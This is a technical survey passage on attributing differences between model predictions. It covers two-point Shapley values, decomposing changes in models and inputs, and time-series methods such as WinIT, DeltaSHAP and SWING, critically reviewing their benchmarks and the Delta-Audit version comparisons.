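With marginal removal, subtraction gives a mean of 172 dollars, fairly close to the two-point attribution's 190.5. But its standard deviation is much larger, and its distribution is negatively skewed, with a long tail on the low side. The two methods differ mainly on individual pairs of houses.

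### Why subtraction gives such scattered values

To see how this can happen, suppose a model computes a house's price as its floor area times a local rate per square foot. House A has 2,000 square feet and a rate of 300 dollars, house B has 2,010 square feet and a rate of 200 dollars, and the baseline has 1,500 square feet and a rate of 250 dollars.

| | Floor area | Local rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
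| Attribution for house A | 137,500 | 87,500 | 225,000 |
| Attribution for house B | 114,750 | −87,750 | 27,000 |
| Difference of attributions (B minus A) | −22,750 | −175,250 | −198,000 |
| Two-point attribution | 2,500 | −200,500 | −198,000 |

House B has 10 extra square feet, and the two-point attribution gives a value of 250 dollars for each, midway between the two local rates. Subtraction gives −2,275 dollars for each. Floor area contributes much less to the price of house B because land there is cheap, and dividing this large change by only 10 square feet gives an absurd number. If the larger house were in the expensive area instead, the same calculation would give +2,775 dollars. The average over both pairs is still 250 dollars because the two errors cancel.

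This probably accounts for much of the wide spread in the King County results, and it means that the spread is partly a product of the conversion. The −22,750 is correct as a change in contribution, but not as a price for 10 square feet.

Xu and colleagues treat the positive skew of the two-point values as a strength because it agrees with what they know about housing. That agreement makes the explanations more plausible, but nobody knows what skew a faithful account of this forest would have. Their table gives p-values of 0.018 for similar houses against valuers' comparables and below 0.001 for random houses against either, although they say that the distributions from these three ways of choosing a reference house did not differ significantly. The means still differ by less than 2 dollars, so the choice hardly affects the average value of a square foot.

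The choice of method matters more for a single explanation. In one example, a house was 430 square feet smaller than its comparable, which lowered its predicted price by $27,000, and had less traffic noise, which raised it by $38,000. A buyer can check both houses. With the marginal method, the buyer would learn that a floor area of 1,360 square feet lowered the predicted price by $97,000, but not which floor area this was measured against.

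### Checks that the two-point attribution can't fail

Xu and colleagues then examined inputs with the same value in both houses. The two-point attribution always gave them zero, while subtraction often didn't, especially with conditional removal. The zeros were guaranteed, because two-point Shapley values follow the unchanged-input rule for any model.

In another test, they took 500 houses and changed only the floor area, in steps of 50 square feet, from 250 below the true figure to 250 above. They then compared the change in predicted price with the amount attributed to floor area. The two-point attribution matched the change exactly, again by construction. Subtraction didn't match it, and conditional removal again did worst.

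The experiment is still informative about subtraction. In the invented model, adding 50 square feet to house A raises its price by 15,000 dollars. Subtraction attributes 13,750 dollars of this to floor area and 1,250 to the local rate, because it calculates the effect of the extra space using the average of house A's rate and the baseline rate. The forest has interactions too, and here the error is easy to see because only one input changed.

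The last check was whether the shares had the expected sign. More floor area and a higher construction grade should raise the price, and more traffic noise should lower it. The two-point attribution agreed with these expectations most often for all three inputs. But Xu and colleagues also counted a pair as agreeing if both houses had the same value for an input and its share was zero, and the two-point attribution always gives a zero share in that case. This helps it most on inputs with few possible values, where ties are common.

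Even without the ties, comparing signs with expectations tests whether the explanations match beliefs about housing, not whether they are faithful to the model. If the forest had wrongly learned that noise makes houses more valuable, a faithful explanation would show the wrong sign and fail the test. Xu and colleagues use the high rates of agreement as evidence both that the explanations are good and that the model has learned sensible relationships, but a single number can't establish both. Agreement generally rose as the two houses became more alike. This fits the earlier argument for nearby baselines, although it could also mean that the forest follows the expected relationships more closely when comparing similar houses.

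A harder test would use pairs of houses that differ in many ways, undo one difference at a time, and compare the resulting change in the model's output with the share attributed to that input. If inputs interact, the two-point attribution could fail this test, so passing it would be some evidence for the method.

Speed is a more practical argument for the two-point attribution. An explanation took 0.08 seconds with this method, 0.19 with TreeSHAP and 1.83 with marginal removal. The two-point attribution can also skip inputs that have the same value in both cases, and each skipped input halves the number of combinations to calculate. But subtraction can reuse each case's explanation in every comparison, as it can with hourly predictions. At these speeds, comparing every pair among 500 houses would take about 15 minutes by subtracting marginal-removal explanations and almost three hours with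 the two-point attribution.

### When the model changes as well

A house-price model stays the same while we compare two houses, but when a person's predicted earnings change over several years, the model may have changed too. Before Xu and colleagues' work, Budhathoki and colleagues proposed two ways to divide such a change. Both satisfy their two axioms, completeness and the unchanged-input rule, and treat the model as one more thing that can change.

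The coarse method has only two shares, one for the model and one for all the inputs together. If the model goes from $f_1$ to $f_2$ while the inputs go from $x_1$ to $x_2$, the model's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f_2(x_1) - f_1(x_1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f_2(x_2) - f_1(x_2)\big].$$

The model's share is the effect of replacing the model, averaged over the old and new inputs. The inputs' share is the effect of replacing the inputs, averaged over the old and new models. The calculation needs four runs. The fine method gives each input a separate share by computing Shapley values with the model as an extra player. This requires considering every combination of changes, so Budhathoki and colleagues use random sampling when there are more than about 30 inputs.

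If both models are weighted sums of the inputs, the two methods agree, and each input's share is its change times the average of its old and new coefficients. Even a linear model has an interaction when its coefficients can change along with the inputs, because the two are multiplied together, as in clicks times cost per click.

To test reliability, Budhathoki and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of true models with one to five inputs, some linear and some polynomial with interactions. They fitted linear regressions and boosted trees to 2,000 cases from each model, then compared the attributions from the fitted models with those from the true ones. The errors were small when the true models were linear, whichever kind of model they fitted, and larger and more variable when the true models were polynomial. Both sets of attributions came from the same method, so the simulation can show how errors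 in a fitted model affect the explanation, but not whether the method divides a change correctly.

### Earnings in 1976 and 1982

Their example with real data uses 595 heads of household from a long-running US survey. They fitted one linear model of log wages to the 1976 answers and another to the 1982 answers, then divided each person's change between the model and the inputs and added up the shares. The change in the model accounted for about 76% of the total, and changes in the inputs, mostly work experience, accounted for 24%. Education's share was zero because nobody's education had changed.

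They explain growth in the logarithm of wages, which makes the growth look small. They report average growth of about 9%, and 34% for the person whose earnings rose most. That person's log wage went from 6.2 to 8.3, so the wage itself rose roughly eightfold.

Budhathoki and colleagues call the model's large share reasonable because the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26 while many workers were moving into poorly paid office jobs. But a lower coefficient only reduces the predicted wages of white-collar workers, so it can't account for a positive share. Other changes in the model must have more than offset it. Inflation was high in those years, and if the survey didn't adjust wages for it, rising prices would also count as a change in the model. The 76% therefore covers everything that raised wages without changing one of the listed inputs.

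They justify the linear models by their R² of about 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems if they fitted the formula as written, without a constant term. Statistical software then usually computes R² relative to zero instead of the average, and almost any model of log wages gets a value close to 1.

### Two paradoxes

Budhathoki and colleagues describe two odd results of their own methods. Suppose a model changes from $f(x) = x$ to $f(x) = -x$ while the input goes from 1 to −1. The output is 1 before and after. Whichever changes first lowers the output by 2, and the other then raises it by 2, so the model and the input each get an attribution of zero when averaged over the two orders. The researchers call such cases contrived, but the example shows that an attribution of zero doesn't mean nothing changed.

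The other paradox, the failure to add up over time, also affects the model's share. Suppose a pay formula gives 1,000 dollars per year of experience, and an employee has 2 years. The employer doubles the rate, and then the employee gains 4 more years.

| | Change of formula | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Experience rises from 2 to 6 years | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
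| Both steps added | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Whole change explained at once | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The single explanation attributes more to the formula because it includes a case that never happened, in which the employee already had 6 years of experience when the rate doubled. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest not averaging over orders when a natural order exists. Here, following the actual order gives 2,000 and 8,000 either way.

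More recent work studies the same question in other fields. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to banks' stress tests and forecasts of credit losses, and cites a companion paper that divides a gap between forecasts among the component models of a larger system. In *Explaining Model Behavior Across Space and Time*, Shaposhnik generalises SHAP to explain why a model gives two cases different values, and extends the method to changes in predicted waiting times. Shaposhnik proves that the method gives correct answers for linear models, but subtraction and the two-point attribution already agree on those models.

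### Whether people benefit

In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of differences with human participants. Their system starts from a comparable house and changes it in small steps into the house being valued, ideally one attribute at a time. It learns steps that aim to match the model's predictions and keep the path short, simple and even. When each attribute changes only once, the path resembles one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over.

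In the study, 330 people recruited online estimated house prices or salaries using one to four comparables. Some saw the comparables alone, some also saw a regression line fitted to them, some saw adjustments that extended the model's local slope in a straight line, and some saw the stepwise adjustments. People who saw the stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups. Straight-line adjustments were no better than unadjusted comparables, as one would expect if the model curves between the two houses. Participants did not rate the stepwise adjustments as significantly more helpful.

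The adjustments don't always add up to the change in the model's output. In an example from the interface, a comparable sold for 600,000 dollars. Reducing its floor area takes off 76,800, improving its condition adds 2,800, and moving it 0.05 miles closer to downtown adds 44,800. These sum to −29,200, but the model's predictions for the two houses differ by −49,800. Most buyers would also be suspicious of such a large adjustment for so short a move.

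Participants estimated real prices and salaries, so the study shows that the explanations helped with valuation. It doesn't show that people understood why the model valued two houses differently. No group saw subtracted attributions. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked seeing one attribute change at a time. One objected that the intermediate hypothetical houses "lack real market prices and aren't reliable". The same objection applies to the Shapley value and integrated gradients, which also run the model on houses that don't exist.

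A study of fraud and other risk decisions is less encouraging about reference cases. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with Shapley explanations that used eight kinds of reference. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight kinds reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. Reference cases selected by the model's output, much like Merrick and Taly's accepted loan applicants, did best on several automated measures of quality, but people tended to find those explanations confusing. References created by altering the case until its outcome changed made people more confident but no more accurate.

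These explanations covered single predictions, and the interface was the same for every kind of reference, so reviewers may not have known what each case was being compared with. A valuer who sees the comparable next to the house knows what the house is being compared with.

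## Tests on hospital and other time series

Two successive predictions for a patient come from overlapping stretches of the same record, and a new pair is available to compare every hour. Researchers have designed several explanation methods for this setting. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues compared 15 methods, including their own, on hospital data, and six of them on other data. They also subtracted the explanation of one prediction from that of a neighbouring prediction and measured how well the result explained the change.

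### FIT and WinIT

FIT, a method from 2020, scores each new reading by how much of the shift in the model's predicted probabilities it accounts for when the other new readings are missing. The score doesn't show whether the reading raised or lowered the risk. FIT also compares a reading only with the prediction made at the same hour, so it can miss delayed effects.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT to catch such delays. Removing a single reading often has little effect because the readings just after it carry much of the same information. WinIT therefore removes whole stretches of a measurement and subtracts. Let $i_a^b$ be how far the prediction at hour $b$ moves when a measurement is hidden from hour $a$ to hour $b$. The score of the reading at hour $a$ is

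$$I(a, b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b.$$

Suppose that hiding a patient's heart rate from hour 3 to hour 5 changes the risk predicted at hour 5 by 12 points, while hiding it from hour 4 to hour 5 changes the risk by 4 points. WinIT then gives the hour 3 reading a score of 12 − 4 = 8. The heart rate scores for hours 3, 4 and 5 add up to 12 because the intermediate terms cancel, but the scores of different measurements don't necessarily add up to any change in the output. WinIT averages these scores over several later predictions and uses a second network to generate plausible replacements for the hidden readings.

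Leung and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. A spike in one input switches the correct label from 0 to 1, either immediately or after a delay. They measured how well each method ranked the spike above other readings, where 1 is a perfect score. FIT scored 0.80 without the delay and 0.002 with it. WinIT scored at least 0.996 in both cases, and integrated gradients scored about 0.4.

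### DeltaSHAP

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, wanted signed shares that a hospital system could calculate in real time. Their method explains the difference between the prediction with the latest readings and the prediction without them:

$$\Delta = f(\text{current window}) - f(\text{current window with the latest readings missing}).$$

DeltaSHAP adds the latest readings one at a time, in 25 random orders, and averages how much each reading changes the prediction. The DeltaSHAP paper tests the method on an LSTM, a network that processes a series step by step. For this network, missing readings are filled with the last known value of the same measurement (forward filling). The resulting attributions approximate two-point Shapley values whose baseline is the current window with old values repeated in its last hour.

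The method then rescales the shares to sum to $\Delta$. This step is unnecessary because the contributions in each order already sum to $\Delta$. In the researchers' ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one by one, leaving out the rescaling changed none of the scores.

However, $\Delta$ can differ from the change between two predictions. In the earlier two-hour model, $f(o, n) = n^2 + on$, readings of 1, 2 and 4 make the output rise by 18, from $f(1, 2) = 6$ to $f(2, 4) = 24$. DeltaSHAP's baseline is $(2, 2)$, where the output is 8, so it explains a rise of 16. The other 2 points come from the window moving forward, which changes the older reading from 1 to 2.

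Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss delayed effects of earlier readings. For the patient whose risk rises from 80% to 85% without new measurements, DeltaSHAP would explain none of the rise, because forward filling recreates the current window exactly.

### How SWING works

SWING, which Kim and colleagues introduced in *Delta-XAI*, explains the whole change, including delayed effects. It modifies integrated gradients in three ways.

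The method's baseline for each prediction is the window one step earlier. To keep the shares complete, the method explains both predictions against each baseline and averages the results. The path from baseline to input passes through every window between them in order, with a straight line between each pair of neighbours. A single straight line between windows a day apart could pass through combinations of readings unlike any patient's.

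Let $P_{s \to e}$ be the list of attributions from integrating the slopes along the record, from the window ending at time $s$ to the window ending at time $e$. For predictions at $T_1$ and $T_2$, the SWING attribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{T_1-1 \to T_2} - P_{T_1-1 \to T_1}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{T_2-1 \to T_2} - P_{T_2-1 \to T_1}\big).$$

If the baseline comes after the target, as it usually does in the last term, the path runs backwards through the record.

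### What remains when the paths cancel

Much of this formula cancels if we list the attributions by slot, meaning a reading's position in the window. The path from $T_1 - 1$ to $T_2$ passes through $T_1$, so subtracting the path from $T_1 - 1$ to $T_1$ leaves $P_{T_1 \to T_2}$. In the other bracket, reversing a path flips the signs of its attributions, so

$$P_{T_2-1 \to T_2} - P_{T_2-1 \to T_1} = P_{T_1 \to T_2-1} + P_{T_2-1 \to T_2} = P_{T_1 \to T_2}.$$

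Both brackets equal the integral along the actual history from $T_1$ to $T_2$, so the baselines disappear and the averaging has no effect. If the predictions are one step apart, the history is a single straight line, and SWING reduces to the two-point attribution that uses the earlier window as the baseline for the later one.

The cancellation is incomplete when we list attributions by clock hour, as Kim and colleagues do. The same slot holds different hours in the two windows, so attributions that would cancel within a slot end up at different hours. Let $H$ be the integral along the history and $A$ the average of the two paths ending at $T_1$, both listed by slot. Let $L$ and $E$ place a list of slots at the clock hours of the later and earlier windows. SWING is then

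$$L(H) + L(A) - E(A).$$

The last two terms contain the same numbers at different hours, so they move credit between hours of the same measurement without changing its total. The choice of baseline affects only this movement.

We can check this with the two-hour model by adding a reading of 1 at hour 0. The earlier window is $(1, 2)$ and its baseline is $(1, 1)$. The later window is $(2, 4)$ and its baseline is the earlier window.

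| Path | Older slot | Newer slot |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$ | 3 | 19 |
| $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ | 0 | 4 |
| $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$ | 3 | 15 |
| $(1, 2)$ to itself | 0 | 0 |

When we list attributions by slot, subtracting them for each pair of paths gives 3 for the older reading and 15 for the newer one. To list them by clock hour, we first average the attributions over the paths to each window. The later window gets 3 at hour 2 and 17 at hour 3, and the earlier window gets 0 at hour 1 and 2 at hour 2. Subtracting the earlier window's values from the later window's gives 0 for hour 1, 1 for hour 2 and 17 for hour 3.

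With integrated gradients and a baseline of zero, the hours' shares were −1, −1 and 20. If each window served as its own baseline, the slots would still get 3 and 15, but the hours would get 1.5, 9 and 7.5. Both sets of hourly shares sum to 18, but the largest share moves from hour 3 to hour 2.

SWING has better properties when a clinician needs only one share per measurement, rather than one for each hour. Summed over the hours, its shares are complete, add up over time, and are zero for any measurement that stayed constant throughout both windows. SWING can meet all three requirements because it uses the history between the two predictions. Its hour-by-hour shares generally don't add up over time, because each pair of predictions has its own baselines.

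### The Delta-XAI benchmark

Kim and colleagues ran SWING and 14 existing methods on two hospital datasets. On a set of movement recordings and two simulated datasets, they compared SWING with only five of those methods. The scores below come from the first version of the paper, from November 2025. A second version followed in April 2026.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Steps per window | Inputs per step |
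|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Death within 24 hours | 48 | 32 |
| PhysioNet 2019 | Sepsis within 12 hours | 48 | 40 |
| Activity | One of seven activities, such as walking or lying | 50 | 12 |
| Delayed Spike | A label that changes two steps after a spike | 40 | 3 |
| Switch-Feature | A label that depends on different inputs at different times | 50 | 3 |

The main tests explain changes in an LSTM's output between adjacent time steps. Most methods ran on the wrapper, the function that returns this change.

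Kim and colleagues evaluate an explanation by ranking the readings by the size of their attributions, replacing the top 50 one after another, and recording how the wrapper's output changes. They replace each reading by forward filling, because zeros and averages produced less realistic records. The 50 readings make up about 3% of the joined series for MIMIC-III and about 41% for Delayed Spike.

### How the scores work

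Let $g_k$ be the wrapper's output after replacing the $k$ highest-ranked readings. The cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, adds up the sizes of all the steps:

$$\text{CPD}(K) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} |g_{k+1} - g_k|.$$

Suppose a patient's risk rose by 40 points. Replacing the top reading reduces the rise to 30, replacing the next one brings it back to 38, and replacing a third reduces it to 36. The steps are 10, 8 and 2 points, so the CPD is 20, although the rise ends only 4 points lower. The CPD adds the sizes of the steps, regardless of direction, so that readings with opposite effects don't cancel out.

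CPD gives little weight to the order within the top 50, so Kim and colleagues also average it over all shorter lists:

$$\text{AUPD}(K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{CPD}(k) + \text{CPD}(k-1)}{2}.$$

For steps of 10, 8 and 2 points, CPD is 20 and AUPD is about 12.7. If the steps came in the opposite order, CPD would still be 20, but AUPD would fall to about 7.3.

Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the 50 lowest-ranked readings. A lower CPP is better, because replacing unimportant readings should hardly change the prediction. The last score is the correlation between the attributions of the highest- and lowest-ranked readings and how much each replacement changed the prediction.

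None of these scores tests completeness, since doubling every attribution leaves the scores unchanged. They also don't test signs, because Kim and colleagues take absolute values of signed attributions to compare them with methods that only give magnitudes. An explanation with every sign reversed would get the same scores, even though a clinician reading it would see each harmful change marked as helpful.

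Evidence about the signs of attributions comes from the researchers' case studies. In *Delta-XAI*, SWING attributes higher risk to falls in blood pressure and blood pH, and lower risk to a rise in oxygen saturation. In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues highlight a patient whose oxygen saturation fell from 92% to 60%. These attributions agree with medical knowledge, but the researchers chose the cases, and a plausible explanation can still misrepresent the model.

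### Subtracting Dynamask explanations

Dynamask, which searches for the readings that best preserve a prediction, is the method Kim and colleagues used to show that subtraction fails. Their scores for MIMIC-III, multiplied by 1,000 except for the correlations, include the following:

| Explanation | CPD | AUPD | CPP | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, two masks subtracted | 0.14 | 0.12 | Not reported | −0.19 |
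| Dynamask on the wrapper | 11.72 | 7.56 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| GradSHAP, two attributions subtracted | 13.73 | 9.05 | 32.97 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 9.10 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| WinIT on the wrapper | 19.64 | 12.25 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| SWING | 23.87 | 16.23 | 17.76 | 0.40 |

Replacing the 50 readings that stood out most in the subtracted masks hardly affected the predicted change. Running Dynamask on the wrapper raised the CPD more than eightyfold. Readings with larger differences between the masks also tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.19).

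This confirms that subtracting masks works poorly, but in the same table subtraction does as well as other common methods. Kim and colleagues calculated the GradSHAP scores by subtracting two attributions. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, running the method on the wrapper gives the same attributions as subtracting, so its scores apply to both. Subtraction therefore has a CPD of 0.14 for Dynamask but more than 13 for GradSHAP and integrated gradients, which are both linear in the model.

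Kim and colleagues compared Dynamask with and without the wrapper on only one dataset and one kind of network. They don't describe how they lined up the two masks before subtracting them. If they subtracted by position, the newest readings in each window, which often matter most, could have had similar mask values that cancelled. Lining up the masks by clock time would have kept the newest hour's full mask values and might have given a better score.

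The comparison also favours the wrapper version by design, because Dynamask then searches for readings that preserve the wrapper's output, and the scores measure effects on that output. The wrapper is a reasonable target, since it returns the change we want to explain. But the better score doesn't make the explanation good, because with a correlation of only 0.04, the size of a mask value is almost unrelated to how much replacing the reading changes that output.

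### Comparing integrated gradients, WinIT and SWING

On MIMIC-III, SWING had the best CPD, and its correlation was more than twice that of integrated gradients. It also had the best CPD of the methods compared when Kim and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a convolutional network or a transformer. On PhysioNet 2019, its CPD was 3.10, compared with 2.68 for integrated gradients, and its correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.11. It took 0.35 seconds per explanation, about four times as long as integrated gradients.

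SWING loses its advantage in CPD over longer gaps. When the predictions are 24 steps apart, its CPD is 41.07, compared with 45.75 for integrated gradients and 58.83 for TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that masks readings at random. All three methods have correlations between 0.20 and 0.22, but SWING still has by far the best CPP.

Most adjacent predictions hardly differ. SWING's average CPD is 397.28 for pairs in which the prediction changed by at least 10 percentage points and 21.25 for the others. Since the overall average is 23.87, the larger changes make up only about 0.7% of the pairs. A clinician is most likely to ask about these larger changes, and SWING does better on them too, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.37 for integrated gradients.

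Oddly, replacing the readings ranked least important often changes the output more than replacing those ranked most important. For integrated gradients on MIMIC-III, replacing the bottom 50 readings moves the output by 33.55 in total, while replacing the top 50 moves it by 13.42. All 14 existing methods show this pattern on both hospital datasets. A random ranking might beat some of them, but Kim and colleagues don't report scores for one. Without those scores, it is hard to judge what counts as a good CPD or whether the subtracted masks did worse than chance.

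In the simulated Delayed Spike data, the spike causes the label to change, so one could test directly whether each method finds it. Kim and colleagues report only removal scores for these data. WinIT gets the highest CPD but also the worst CPP and a correlation of −0.02, whereas in Leung and colleagues' test on similar data it found the spike almost every time. The two tests used different networks and explained different outputs, so both results may be right, but removal scores alone don't show whether a method identified the cause.

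### Forward filling favours some explanations

The choice of replacement probably explains some of these results. Forward filling replaces a reading with the value from the previous hour, and SWING's attributions for adjacent predictions also depend on how readings changed from one hour to the next. If a patient's blood pressure has been the same for three hours, SWING gives the latest reading an attribution of zero, and forward filling that reading leaves the input unchanged.

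Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero compares each reading with the average, which is zero on a standardised scale, whereas forward filling replaces it with the previous reading. Integrated gradients can therefore give a large attribution to a blood pressure that is low but steady, although forward filling would leave that reading unchanged. If the blood pressure has just returned to average, integrated gradients gives the new reading an attribution of zero, but forward filling would restore the abnormal value and might change the prediction a lot. This could be why the bottom-ranked readings matter more than the top-ranked ones.

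The test therefore scores methods on how well they identify readings that would change the output if they had stayed at their previous values. This is a sensible way to evaluate explanations of a change, but it is close to what SWING is designed to measure. A method with a different baseline can score worse even if it makes no error about the model.

DeltaSHAP's advantage also came mostly from replacing readings the same way as the evaluation, rather than from averaging over many combinations of readings. Kim and colleagues evaluated it by forward filling a quarter of the latest readings. Its AUPD on MIMIC-III, multiplied by 10,000, was 22.59, while the best of the other methods reached 13.95. When they filled missing readings with zeros inside DeltaSHAP but kept forward filling in the evaluation, its AUPD fell to 8.49, below integrated gradients at 13.46. Using one random order instead of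 25 lowered it only from 22.59 to 22.14.

DeltaSHAP did less well when the researchers replaced the readings it ranked highest and measured how much the model's accuracy fell across the whole test set. On one of these scores for MIMIC-III, FIT and integrated gradients both beat it.

Leung and colleagues warn that how readings are hidden can reverse conclusions about which method is best. Hiding a single reading may leave its information in the next one. Also hiding all later readings of the same measurement avoids this, but favours methods that pick early readings, because hiding those removes more data. A compromise is to stop hiding readings once the measurement has changed by a standard deviation. They recommend reporting results for several such strategies, and it would be useful to repeat the *Delta-XAI* comparison this way.

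### The best CPD goes to an answer to another question

Kim and colleagues also removed parts of SWING for predictions 24 steps apart on MIMIC-III.

| Version | CPD | CPP | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWING, baseline one step earlier | 41.07 | 60.29 | 0.21 |
| Without averaging over two baselines | 55.01 | 71.01 | 0.19 |
| Zero baseline and straight paths | 45.82 | 104.05 | 0.20 |
| Each window as its own baseline | 33.80 | 82.28 | 0.11 |
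| Baseline three steps earlier | 42.00 | 68.53 | 0.19 |
| Baseline ten steps earlier | 41.02 | 76.55 | 0.17 |

The version without averaging has the best CPD, but it doesn't explain the day's change. Its two predictions have different baselines, so its shares sum to the difference between two hourly changes in risk, as shown earlier.

CPD can't detect this problem because it uses only the ranking of the readings. Replacing the readings behind a recent hourly change may well have a strong effect on the output, but that doesn't make the attributions a correct account of the day. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as accepting a slightly worse CPD for better preservation. Completeness is a stronger reason to keep the averaging when attributions are listed by clock hour.

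CPP ranges from 60.29 to 82.28 across the versions that differ only in the distance to the baseline. By the earlier derivation, this distance could affect the scores only through numerical error if the attributions stayed in their slots. The range fits attributions listed by clock hour, where the baseline still affects which hours get the credit. The ablation therefore measures both how SWING spreads credit across hours and whether its paths are realistic.

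The benchmark omits the simplest alternative for adjacent predictions, integrated gradients with the earlier window as the baseline. SWING gives exactly these attributions before the move to clock hours. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much the additional paths contribute.

### A test on data-centre sensors

Rajkumar and colleagues did include that rival when they adapted SWING to monitor computer equipment. They simulated 48 hours of readings from temperature and power sensors, added faults, and trained a network to predict anomalies. They mainly aimed to save computation by explaining a change only when the anomaly score or the sensor readings behaved unusually. For the temperature sensors, this happened at about 8% of steps. At other steps, the system displays its last explanation, labelled as old because it doesn't account for the current change. During testing, the system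 produced at least one new explanation for 12 of the 13 fault periods.

They then tested whether the explanations identified the readings behind a change. For 50 pairs of adjacent windows, they replaced up to eight of the highest-ranked readings with their average training values, which are zero after standardisation. If $\Delta s$ is the original change in the anomaly score and $\Delta s_k$ the change after replacing $k$ readings, an explanation's score is the average of

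$$|\Delta s| - |\Delta s_k|$$

over $k = 1, \dots, 8$. A positive score means that the replacements made the change smaller.

| Explanation | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values | 0.026 | −0.010 to 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients with zero baseline, subtracted | 0.024 | −0.015 to 0.070 |
| LIME | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.045 |
| Integrated gradients with the earlier window as baseline | 0.006 | −0.041 to 0.053 |
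| SWING | −0.015 | −0.059 to 0.031 |

Ordinary subtraction beat SWING by 0.039, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.077. In the wider experiments, SWING's attributions summed almost exactly to the change in the anomaly score, but this didn't help it here. Every method's own interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that any of them reliably found the responsible readings.

Rajkumar and colleagues did not closely replicate *Delta-XAI*. They used baselines five steps earlier instead of one, and mostly joined them to the inputs with straight lines that skip the windows in between. When attributions are listed by slot, their version is the average of a two-point attribution and an ordinary difference of attributions, so its paths don't fully cancel. They also used only one trained network and one simulated record, and the 50 pairs overlapped in time.

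Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did well when readings were set to zero, but that replacement suits the method because it matches the baseline. Forward filling suits SWING for the same reason. A fairer comparison would run both methods under both replacements and include a random ranking each time.

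## Comparing two models, two classes or two groups

In the hospital tests, the model stayed the same while the patient's record changed. When a company replaces one version of a model with another, the same customer can get a different score from the same details. This case is simpler because there is only one input, so nobody has to line up two windows or decide which readings changed.

### Two versions of a model

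In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) use occlusion, with a baseline taken from the training data, to explain the outputs of a model's old and new versions for the same input. They then subtract the old attribution from the new one and call the result Delta-Attribution.

Let $f_A$ be the old version, $f_B$ the new one and $x_{-i}$ the input with entry $i$ set to its baseline. The subtracted share of input $i$ is

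$$\big[f_B(x) - f_B(x_{-i})\big] - \big[f_A(x) - f_A(x_{-i})\big] = g(x) - g(x_{-i}), \qquad g = f_B - f_A.$$

The right-hand side is the share that occlusion gives when it explains $g$ directly, so subtraction is exact however nonlinear the two versions are. Both versions take the same input, so the method only has to be linear in the model and use the same baseline for both. The equality proof for overlapping windows also needed a condition on unused inputs. Hemmat and Fatemi also explain the same class for both versions, the one that the new version predicts. If they explained each version's own predicted class, the subtraction would mix two different scores.

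The shares may still not add up to the change in score. Hemmat and Fatemi measure this gap and put it down to occlusion not being complete. When the gap is large, they recommend checking the result with a method such as integrated gradients. But the subtracted shares of a complete method sum to

$$\big[f_B(x) - f_A(x)\big] - \big[f_B(b) - f_A(b)\big],$$

so a gap remains whenever the two versions disagree at the baseline. If the new version simply adds 5 points to everyone's score, no input's share changes, and the explanation leaves out the whole increase. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the change at the baseline as a separate item.

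Hemmat and Fatemi made 45 comparisons, using five kinds of classifier, three standard datasets and three changes of settings for each kind. The table gives averages for each kind of classifier. The last column is the correlation, across cases, between the total size of the subtracted shares and the size of the change in score.

| Classifier | Total size of subtracted shares | Gap between shares and change in score | Correlation |
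|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Logistic regression's score is a weighted sum, and occlusion is complete for weighted sums, so the model's gap of 0.53 must come from disagreement at the baseline.

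The rows are hard to compare because the scores have different scales. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers don't provide the kind of score the other three do, so Hemmat and Fatemi used the log-odds of their predicted probabilities. They added $10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, a probability of 100% has a score of about 20.7, but 99% has a score of only 4.6, so a forest can appear to change a lot when one tree changes its vote. This may be why these two kinds of classifier have the largest shifts.

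In five comparisons, the gap was zero and both versions had the same ten most important inputs. In all five, the two settings define the same classifier. For example, in one pair of forests, the number of inputs tried at each split was set to either the square root or the base-2 logarithm of the total. With 13 inputs, both round down to 3. Hemmat and Fatemi present these cases as harmless updates that their method correctly recognises, but any explanation method would find no difference between identical models, so the cases only check the software.

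A correlation can also make a trivial update look important. Hemmat and Fatemi list a support vector machine on the Wine dataset among their strongest results, with a correlation of 0.956. The update changed the formula used to calculate one setting. Both formulas give the same value on standardised data like this, so the correlation is probably between rounding errors.

### Explaining where two classifiers disagree

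One can also build a new classifier that outputs whether two others disagree, and explain that classifier instead of subtracting explanations of the original two. *Explaining the Differences of Decision Boundaries in Trained Classifiers* (Maier, 2022) applies SHAP to such a "difference classifier", which merges the two models' labels.

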